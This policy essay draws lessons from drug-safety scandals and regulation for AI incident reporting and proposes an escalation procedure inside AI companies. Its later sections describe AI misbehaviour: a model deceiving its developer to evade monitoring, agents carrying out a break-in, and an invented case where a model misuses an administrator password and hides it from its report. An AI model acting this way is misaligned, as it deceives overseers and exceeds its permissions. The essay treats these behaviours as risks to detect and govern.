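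Finally, the rule leaves out what a company learns while it waits. After the Avandia dispute, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to run large trials to rule out harm to the heart. The trials were expensive and designed only to show safety. But in 2015 one of them showed that a newer class of drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, helped against heart failure, and companies went on to test them as heart failure treatments, as AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* describes. Nobody could have included that benefit in the sum beforehand. A company learns nothing like this from a delay without new tests, and it can sometimes learn as much from releasing a product to a small group first as from testing during a delay.

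*p* is the hardest number to supply because it can't be estimated from the famous cases. An AI company could start to measure it by recording each concern when it is raised, along with the tester's estimate of the chance that it is right, and checking a year later how every concern turned out.

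## The laws that followed and what they changed

Most of the drug scandals led to new laws or rules. Lawmakers usually gave regulators more power over companies and more information from them, but did much less to change how companies and agencies treat people who raise concerns internally.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Frances Kelsey had to keep restarting a 60-day review period because a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object before the period ended. The Drug Amendments of 1962 (Public Law 87-781), which President Kennedy signed that October, required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug.

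The law also addressed the practice of handing out drugs as supposed research, as Merrell had done with thalidomide. Under the amendments and the rules that followed in 1963, a company had to submit its animal data and its plans before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to get their patients' consent in most cases.

Two less famous provisions mattered later. One required companies to keep records of side effects after approval and report them to the FDA. The other made a drug legally "adulterated" if it was produced in breach of good manufacturing practice, even if nobody could find a fault in a particular tablet. This allowed prosecutors to charge a GSK subsidiary over the Cidra plant in 2010 without showing that its drugs had hurt anyone.

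The best-known change required companies to prove that a drug was effective, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". This had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but the scandal won the votes for Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. The requirement also helped later safety reviewers, because a controlled trial that measures benefit can also reveal harm, as VIGOR did. The FDA reviewed drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

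The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had harmed patients more than it helped them, because the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year to 16. Critics replied that the fall had begun before the law passed and that many of the earlier drugs added little to existing treatments.

### The oversight board and the reports of 2006

In February 2005, three months after David Graham's testimony on Vioxx, the FDA's parent department announced a Drug Safety Oversight Board. Its members came from the FDA and other federal bodies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs. Their tasks included advising on how to handle a drug's risks and settling disputes between FDA offices. The outside members had no earlier approval to defend. But the board met in private, and a deputy director of the drug centre chaired it, so a scientist in dispute with the centre's managers would have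 faced a board led by one of them.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2006 that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about a risk in a drug already on sale. The FDA's drug centre was testing a procedure for staff dissent, but the auditors did not consider it independent because the centre's director decided whether a case could proceed, chose the head of the panel and made the final decision. Ellis Unger encountered much the same weakness ten years later.

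That September the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published *The Future of Drug Safety*. It recommended that the FDA's safety office share authority over marketed drugs with the office that approves them, and that a member of the safety office join every review team. It also recommended that Congress let the FDA order studies and label changes.

### The 2007 Act

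Congress granted most of the powers over companies in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (Public Law 110-85), which became law on 27 September 2007.

| Earlier failure | What the Act changed |
|---|---|
| Merck put off a trial that could have settled Vioxx's heart risk | The FDA can order a company to run a study after approval if there are signs of a serious risk |
| VIGOR's results took 22 months to reach the Vioxx label | The FDA can order a label change on a fixed timetable |
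| Doctors could read a favourable paroxetine trial years before an unfavourable one | Sponsors must register most trials and post the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data |
| Graham had to arrange his own study of patient records | The FDA must build a system, later called Sentinel, that can analyse the records of 100 million people |
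| Reviewers' objections could stay inside the agency | The FDA must publish its file on a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approval, including disagreements in the review team |

Under the label provision, section 505(o)(4) of the main US drug law, the FDA notifies the company of new safety information, and the company has 30 days to propose a label change or explain why none is needed. If the two sides disagree, they have up to 30 days to discuss it. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, which the company must follow within another 15. The whole process can take 90 days, plus the time the FDA takes to review the company's response.

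The timetable starts only when the FDA writes to the company. The Act still sets no deadline for officials to settle disagreements among themselves before then, which is the stage where the evaluator's memo on Avandia and heart failure, approved by Rosemary Johann-Liang, stalled.

The rule on publishing files is the only one that directly protects the FDA's own dissenters. It also forbids managers from altering a scientific review once it is final. The Act allowed drug companies to take certain disputes to the oversight board but gave individual reviewers no such right.

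### The independent safety office that Congress rejected

Senators Chuck Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed going further. Their bills of 2005 (S. 930) and 2007 (S. 468) would have created a separate FDA centre for drugs already on the market. Its director would have reported directly to the commissioner, and the centre could have ordered studies, changed labels and withdrawn drugs without the consent of the office that had approved them.

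Supporters relied on Graham's argument that officials who approve a drug are slow to admit a mistake. The approving office would also have found it harder to overrule a director with a separate budget and staff. Opponents replied that the approving office knew more about a drug's benefits and its alternatives. Two centres might also give doctors conflicting advice. The new centre would have had a bias of its own, since the public would blame it for missing harms but rarely for removing useful drugs.

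Grassley then proposed an amendment based on the Institute of Medicine's compromise of shared authority. The Senate rejected it by 47 votes to 46 on 9 May 2007.

The bias argument is strong against an office that decides alone, but weaker against one that can only investigate and publish. Alastair Wood and two colleagues had proposed an office of the second kind in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998, modelled on the US board that investigates air crashes. The European Union chose something in between. Since 2012, a separate committee has assessed the risks of marketed medicines and made recommendations, which other bodies turn into decisions. It is hard to tell whether this works better than the American arrangement, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

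### The 15-day report

Section 314.80 of the FDA's regulations now sets out the 1962 reporting duty in detail. A company that sells a drug must tell the FDA within 15 days when it learns of a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" includes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. "Unexpected" means the label doesn't mention it. The company must report even if it doubts that the drug caused the event, and the report does not count as an admission that it did. In trials, the company first judges whether the drug may have caused the event. If it may have, and the patient died or nearly died, the company has only seven days to report.

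This low threshold makes it hard for the company to explain a case away, but individual reports are much better at revealing rare harms such as liver failure than at revealing extra heart attacks in older people. US doctors are also generally not required to report side effects. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%.

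The deadline also applies only to the sender. French patients paid for a similar gap with the drug Mediator.

### Mediator

The French company Servier sold Mediator (benfluorex) from 1976 to 2009. Its official use was treating overweight people with diabetes, but many doctors prescribed it for weight loss, and about five million people took it. The body turns both benfluorex and fenfluramine into norfenfluramine. Manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant, worldwide in 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

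That chemistry was a reason to suspect Mediator before anyone had counted any cases. In 1998 three doctors at the national health insurer warned the French drug agency about Mediator's use for weight loss. In 1999 a cardiologist in Marseille reported a patient with heart valve damage. Doctors in Spain published another case in 2003, and Servier stopped selling the drug there the same year. The French agency's committees discussed Mediator repeatedly but left it on sale.

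The agency had few reports, and each patient might have had another cause, since leaky valves are common in older people. A cardiologist might not even ask about a diabetes pill. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, did ask. She and her colleagues compared 27 patients who had unexplained valve leaks with 54 similar patients whose leaks had a known cause:

| | Took benfluorex | Did not |
|---|---|---|
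| Unexplained valve leak | 19 | 8 |
| Leak with a known cause | 3 | 51 |

The odds ratio is (19 ÷ 8) ÷ (3 ÷ 51), or about 40. It fell to 17 after adjustment for weight, diabetes and earlier use of a related drug. The study was small, but the health insurer then checked the records of about a million people with diabetes and found that those who had taken Mediator were about three times as likely to be hospitalized with leaking heart valves. The agency suspended the drug in November 2009. Estimates of the deaths it caused in France range from about 500 to 2,000.

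Frachon published a book in June 2010 with the subtitle *Combien de morts?* ("How many deaths?"). Servier won a court order to remove the subtitle, but an appeal court allowed it again in January 2011. That month, government inspectors reported that the agency had grounds in 1999 to withdraw Mediator.

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter, and fined it €2.7 million. The court also fined the drug agency €303,000 for negligence. In December 2023 an appeal court added a conviction for fraud, raised Servier's fines to about €9 million and ordered it to repay more than €400 million to health insurers. Servier, which denied deceiving anyone, took the case to France's highest court.

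France enacted Law 2011-2012 on 29 December 2011, before the trial. The law replaced the agency with a new one and made companies disclose their payments to doctors. It also let the regulator require trials comparing drugs with existing treatments, and protected people who report a danger in good faith. The agency's expert committees must now publish their debates and votes, including minority opinions, so a specialist who is outvoted on a drug like Mediator will at least leave a public record. But as in the United States, lawmakers did more to improve the flow of information than to set deadlines for officials to act on it.

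### What researchers have measured

Compliance with the rule on trial results was poor at first but improved. Monique Anderson and colleagues reported in 2015 that sponsors had posted results within a year for 13% of the trials the law probably covered. In a 2020 *Lancet* study of 4,209 later trials, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and by the time of the study for 64%. Drug companies did better than universities, perhaps because they have staff for the paperwork. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of a violation until April 2021, more than 13 years after the Act.

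Companies have also been slow to complete the studies they owe the FDA. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 such studies from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed just over half of them and had not started about a fifth. Some studies stop for good reasons. In 2010 the FDA halted a trial it had required, which compared Avandia with Actos, because of growing doubts about Avandia's safety.

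In Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep the patient records, run the FDA's analysis on their own computers and send back summary results. Some of these results have led to label changes. In 2013 the FDA changed the label of a rotavirus vaccine after a Sentinel study found about 1.5 extra cases of a bowel obstruction per 100,000 first doses. In 2020 it added skin cancer to the label of the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide because Sentinel had found about one extra case a year for every 16,000 patients. Individual reports could hardly have revealed either figure. That same year the FDA gave the asthma drug montelukast a boxed warning about psychiatric effects, although a Sentinel study had found no increase, because officials judged case reports more trustworthy.

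Nobody has measured whether the 2007 Act made FDA staff more willing to object. The Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed them again in later years, but the results cannot separate the Act's effect from that of leadership changes. The published files do not show this either, because they omit objections that nobody wrote down. All of these reforms were in place when officials overrode reviewers in 2025 and 2026.

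### AI reporting duties in December 2026

Lawmakers regulating AI have borrowed from this system before any comparable disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that governments collect reports of harm from AI in use, even where existing powers would let them act on those reports. California enacted SB 53 three months later. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

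In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company following the code complies with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
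|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or basic rights; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
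| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Purely internal use | Covered, with regular risk summaries | Covered, with regular risk summaries | Covered, with regular risk summaries | Code covers a model's whole life, including development |
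| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 | No fixed annual audit; the EU can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a company to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

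### What the definitions leave out

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
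- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last, deception by a model, can be reported before anyone suffers harm, and it does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible, because such tests exist to find bad behaviour and companies should not fear running them. But it lets a company repeatedly see a model hide its reasoning in these tests without having to file an incident report with the state. A drug company must report a single unexplained liver failure even if it thinks the drug did not cause it, while the state AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has happened and its cause is fairly clear.

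California's rules and the EU's would probably treat the Hugging Face break-in differently. OpenAI could argue that it fell outside all four of California's categories unless the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls. The EU code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

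The states' reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a company that is still investigating may say it hasn't discovered one yet. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72 hours once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and Illinois does the same. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls that window considerably shorter than California's. The wording that sets the starting point may matter more than the length of the window, because the managers at Cidra could have avoided reaching a conclusion about the mixed-up tablets for months.

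A short deadline can produce poor reports, since a company may not understand a model's behaviour in three days. Under the EU code, a company therefore reports the basic facts first, gives an update at least every four weeks and provides a full account within 60 days of resolving the problem. Under draft EU guidance on damage to infrastructure, a company that can't tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible should file anyway, according to the law firm Freshfields. The EU code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

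### Internal use, audits and secrecy

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York the state's office must agree to it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company should disclose about internal use. A company could therefore comply by sending a page of reassurances, and the state would have no raw data to check them against.

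Illinois's audits address part of that problem. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess whether the developer has given its senior safety staff real authority. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. A similar rule would have barred Michael Weinblatt from chairing the VIGOR committee while he owned Merck stock.

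The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor need not establish whether the company reported every incident. The auditor also checks whether the company did what it promised, without judging whether the promises were good enough.

All three states keep individual incident reports out of public records, but the FDA publishes side-effect reports with names removed so that outside researchers can look for patterns. Some secrecy is reasonable for AI, but the states will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public, including outside evaluators, can also file reports, but officials do not have to read them.

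The state penalties are small for these companies. A firm with $10 billion in annual revenue risks at most $1 million for a first failure to report in any of the three states, while the EU could fine it $300 million. The EU has had its enforcement powers only since August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit.

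The EU code also suggests a way to measure whether new rules make staff more willing to speak, which nobody measured at the FDA. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. The code does not require a company to run such a survey or publish the answers. To measure the effect of new rules, a company could ask the same questions every year, starting before the rules change.

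## An escalation procedure for an AI company

SB 53 and similar laws let AI companies decide most of what happens between a tester's first worry and a launch. The drug cases suggest how a company could handle that period better, but only where medicines and AI models raise the same problem.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Most of the FDA's dissenters were arguing about whether to grant or restrict permission to sell a drug. An AI company usually does not need such permission to sell a model. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes much of the FDA's power to its control over entry to the market, and finds that the agency is less effective once a drug is on sale. Doctors and insurers can also refuse a drug they distrust, whereas AI companies reach their users through few such intermediaries.

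A model can do damage before release, unlike an untested pill that stays in the laboratory. Apollo Research checks whether models covertly work against their developers. According to its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An escalation procedure that begins when managers set a launch date therefore begins too late.

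Drug researchers can count heart attacks in much the same way in every trial and compare them with a placebo group. AI companies have no standard count of users harmed, but their testers can repeat a test thousands of times in a few days, while Merck needed years to get an answer from a new trial. "We need more data" is therefore a weaker excuse for an AI company.

An AI company may also settle a dispute about a launch in less than a week, far faster than an FDA appeal. Governments struggle to keep up, a problem Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

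Finally, a full account of how a model evades its monitors might help an attacker, a risk that did not arise in disclosing that Vioxx causes heart attacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

These differences matter less for how managers treat bad news than for statistics, law and timing. Cheryl Eckard's managers ignored her for reasons unrelated to the differences between tablets and software.

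### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Some researchers want to remove the first difference by law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and concludes that general-purpose models may be at least as risky as the FDA's highest class of medical devices. It recommends requiring developers to show a regulator that a model is safe before selling it and to report near misses. It also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's earlier paper *An FDA for AI*, also urges governments to consider an approval system for frontier models.

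AI Now calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks drug-style tests suit a particular use of AI, such as a medical product, better than a general model whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. Drug regulators face this difficulty too. Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide without predicting that it would cause babies to be born with missing limbs.

The cost of approvals is harder to dismiss. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that expensive approvals could favour large companies, and that a regulator might depend on the industry for expertise. The FDA already depends on the companies it regulates for money. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the agency's work.

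Other critics object to giving a government this power at all. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance, and recommends voluntary testing and a rapid response to specific threats instead. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects such a regulator to punish companies the government dislikes. Since 2025, political appointees have several times blocked products that FDA staff supported, which gives that fear some basis.

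The critics have prevailed in Washington for now. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. But the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June does not require licensing or advance clearance, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says companies can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners. Just Security argues that the order creates the tools for a compulsory review, including a benchmark for dangerous models, but does not make it binding. The benchmark measures only skill at cyberattacks, so a model that deceived its users but was mediocre at hacking would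 not qualify.

An AI company would still need an internal escalation procedure under an approval law. Ranbaxy sent false data to regulators who had the power to reject its drugs, and the people who knew the data was false were inside the company.

### From a worry to a written answer

The procedure starts with a written claim in which the employee states what she found, how she found it, how sure she is and what she wants the company to do. Eckard gave her most urgent advice by phone, so her managers had no document to answer. The employee also needs to be able to report a judgement without numbers to support it, because the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users could only say that it felt slightly off.

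Writing a claim takes an hour or two. The strongest objection will come from the company's lawyers, since a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions a court that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But a sensible written answer to the warning is also evidence, and it helps a company that took the warning seriously.

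The claim then goes to a senior safety officer whose targets and bonus do not depend on the release date. At Cidra, the people who heard Eckard's warning were responsible for the plant's output and quality. The company has to pay for the officer and her own staff, and she must be available during every launch. Critics can fairly say that no employee is fully independent, especially one who owns shares, and that she will know the product less well than the people who built it. She should therefore hear the product team's case, but the team should not be able to close the claim.

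She has two working days to accept the claim, reject it with reasons, or order a specific test and set a date for the result. If she does not answer, the launch stays on hold, whereas in Kelsey's day a regulator's silence favoured the drug company. A deadline might also have shortened the 18-month wait for Avandia's heart failure warning.

A short deadline could lead to hasty refusals, or let a pile of minor complaints block every release. The company could apply the automatic hold only to serious harms, as defined in its safety framework. That would leave out harms nobody had thought of, so the officer also needs the power to add other claims to those that trigger the hold.

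### Dissent and the power to pause

If the officer rejects the claim, the employee can attach a signed page that nobody may edit. The executive must reply to it in writing before approving the launch. Signed reviews helped the FDA reverse its decision on Tzield. The rule should also let employees object that the company is being too cautious, as dissenters in that case thought the FDA was.

This takes perhaps a day of two people's time. The main risk is that staff will file so many objections to protect themselves that executives start skimming them. A one-page limit helps, and so does requiring a forecast that someone can check later, because a person who objects to everything will soon have a poor forecasting record.

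A signed dissent cannot stop a launch, as Ellis Unger found when the FDA approved eteplirsen over his objections. The next step is a committee of three to five people from outside the company who own none of its shares and can pause a model's release or internal use. The committee needs direct access to test results and at least one member who can interpret them. Otherwise it will have to rely on the managers it is supposed to check, as Ranbaxy's directors did. It also needs more formal power than a drug trial's data monitoring committee, because it usually has no regulator to enforce its concerns.

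Few companies have promised anything so definite. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. They gave companies a median score of 20% for risk governance, but a company that adopted the best practices found across the group would score 75%.

The committee's fees are small compared with the revenue a pause could cost. The strongest objection to a pause is that competitors will not pause, so the company may lose customers without making the world safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up, and an agreement to do so would weaken this objection. The committee could also be too cautious, as an independent drug safety office might have been. A pause should therefore expire after seven days unless the committee renews it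 and publishes at least a short reason.

### Assessors inside the company

A committee can be wrong, or the company can keep evidence from it, so staff need a named recipient for their warnings outside the company. Alexander Walker could go to the FDA, which had the power to demand Bayer's report on Trasylol. SB 53 lets an AI tester take some warnings to officials, but those officials may not be able to judge a model's behaviour within a week.

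Embedded assessors, a better candidate that emerged in 2026, are outside evaluators who work in the company's offices with access like an employee's. Other industries have had something similar for decades. Charnock and colleagues note that the US regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

The first attempts at this access were useful but limited. Some of the weaknesses METR found at Anthropic would have been hard for an outsider to guess, and Anthropic fixed one in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declines to fix a weakness. At OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

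Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of escalation. The assessor first reports to a senior employee who is formally responsible for safety. If the problem is serious or remains unsolved, the assessor takes it to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. They recommend that companies adopt the first two levels now. They would add the third as these assessments mature, because a company that hosts assessors voluntarily may refuse if the assessors can report it to the government.

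Escalation can fail at each level, because the safety executive may play down a finding that would be expensive to address, and the board may lack independence or the power to act. Charnock and colleagues therefore also want individual assessors to be free to report serious risks to the authorities without punishment from the AI company or their own employer. They don't specify which findings should trigger escalation. This matters most just before a launch, when the assessors and the company could spend the remaining days arguing about whether a problem is serious enough to escalate.

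Companies have begun to host assessors, on varying terms. Anthropic pledged them permanent access in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). By October, six METR employees were working in its offices (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive details. Amodei has said the company may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

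OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models undermine attempts to align or control them. Their access is limited, but Apollo may describe the limits publicly. If OpenAI withheld an important record, readers could at least learn that Apollo had not seen it.

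An assessor with access may still have no influence over a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole effort may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The procedure therefore connects the assessor to a committee that can pause the launch.

The assessors need desks, laptops and staff time from the company. The strongest objection is that they will learn valuable secrets and take them to a rival or have them stolen. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, logs of what assessors open, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. That wait might make an assessor a smaller risk than an employee who can change jobs freely. The public version of a finding can leave out the method that produced the failure, to keep it from attackers.

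Charnock and colleagues also count it as a risk for companies that staff may tell an assessor about worries they have not raised with managers. An escalation procedure benefits from these disclosures, but only if staff know they are allowed to make them. After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact with METR, few employees would rely on an unwritten understanding that they may speak to assessors this way.

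### Protection and a later check

A promise not to retaliate does little unless someone checks that the company keeps it. Dinesh Thakur had nobody to protect him at Ranbaxy after Rajinder Kumar left. For a year after someone makes a serious claim, the company should need the outside committee's approval to dismiss or demote them, cut their pay or cancel their shares. The company would have to show that it would have taken the same action without the claim.

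Managers will object that poor performers could file claims to protect their jobs, and some probably would. The committee can check for this by reviewing performance records from before the claim, and it should let the company suspend an employee's access at once if she appears to be stealing secrets. The rule offers less protection against subtler punishments, such as dull assignments and withheld invitations.

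The last step is to find out who was right. As with David Graham's five drugs, that requires predictions made in advance, so everyone who rules on a claim should give a probability for something that people can later observe. A simple score is

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose a tester says there is a 70% chance that a flaw will reappear in new tests, and a product manager says 20%. If it reappears, the tester scores 0.09 and the manager 0.64. If it does not, she scores 0.49 and he scores 0.04.

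One result is weak evidence, but after 50 claims the company would know whose warnings to trust and which managers dismiss too many. The main objection is that a successful fix prevents the disaster that would have confirmed the warning. The company should therefore score whether the flaw was real, which it can usually test, rather than wait for someone to get hurt. It also should not punish people for low success rates, because a delay can be worthwhile even if the warning is probably wrong.

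### An invented case, nine days before launch

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can work on customers' software for hours without supervision. Nine days before the launch, an evaluator finishes 400 test runs. Each run includes a clear rule, such as a ban on using the administrator's password. In three runs, the model broke the rule and left the violation out of its final report.

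The observed rate is 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. To allow for chance, the evaluator calculates a 95% interval. It runs from about 0.15%, the rate at which three or more cases would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 2.2%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. In a million similar runs, she would expect about 7,500 concealed violations, though anything from about 1,500 to 22,000 would fit her data.

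The product team reasonably replies that two of the three cases came from the same task, so the behavior may be an oddity that customers would rarely trigger. The safety officer orders 4,000 runs on new tasks. A second model flags suspicious runs, and people read those along with a random sample of the rest. They find 22 cases, a rate of 0.55% (0.34% to 0.83%), so the behavior is not confined to one task.

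Engineers then add a filter to block forbidden actions, and the model completes 400 more runs without a violation. The officer approves the launch. The evaluator objects, because a filter that did nothing would still have a fair chance of passing this test:

(1 − 0.0055)^400 ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

The outside committee agrees that the test was too small. It pauses the launch and asks for 4,000 runs with the filter on. These produce two violations, a rate of 0.05% (0.006% to 0.18%), or about 500 in a million runs. The committee allows the release if the model asks a person before using administrator powers. The model launches four days late.

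| When | Decision | How it could fail | What a reader of the record would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days before launch | The evaluator files a claim and recommends a delay | She waits until she is certain, or her manager relabels the cases as test errors | Her original wording, the three transcripts and the time she filed |
| 8 days before | The safety officer restricts the model's use inside the company | A team keeps an unrestricted copy because its work depends on it | Who lost access, and when |
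| 7 days before | The officer orders 4,000 new runs | The product team chooses easy tasks | The list of tasks and who chose them |
| 4 days before | The officer approves the launch, and the evaluator signs a minority view | She is tired or afraid and signs nothing | Both arguments, including the 11% calculation |
| 3 days before | The committee pauses the launch for up to seven days, and the embedded assessor gets the same file | The company withholds details of the filter | What the committee and the assessor asked for, and what they received |
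| 4 days after the planned date | The company launches with the new approval rule | Customers complain, and the product team quietly drops the rule | The condition, who may lift it, and the test results in the system card |
| The following year | The committee reviews any move to dismiss or demote the evaluator | Her manager gives her dull work instead | Her role, pay and ratings before and after the claim |
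| 6 months after launch | Someone outside the product team checks 20,000 real runs, where the last test predicts about ten violations | Customers' privacy settings hide the runs that matter | Everyone's forecasts beside the result |

If the committee had allowed the launch on the original date, the evaluator could still have taken her objection to the embedded assessor, who could have raised it with the board. SB 53 might not have protected her, since a misused password would seldom cause harm on the scale the law covers. Her right to speak to the assessor would have to come from her contract.

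The record would let a reader judge the safety officer's decision to launch more fairly, though it looks poor in hindsight. She had ordered a proper test of the flaw and had a working filter. Her mistake was to accept a test of the filter that was a tenth the size of the first test. The company could prevent this by requiring retests to be at least as large as the test that found the problem.

The invented case is easy because the company can reproduce the flaw, which appears often enough to be counted. If the evaluator had seen one strange run and could not reproduce it, 4,000 more tests might not have settled the question. The committee would then have had to decide how far to trust her judgement, and her past forecasts would have been some of its best evidence.
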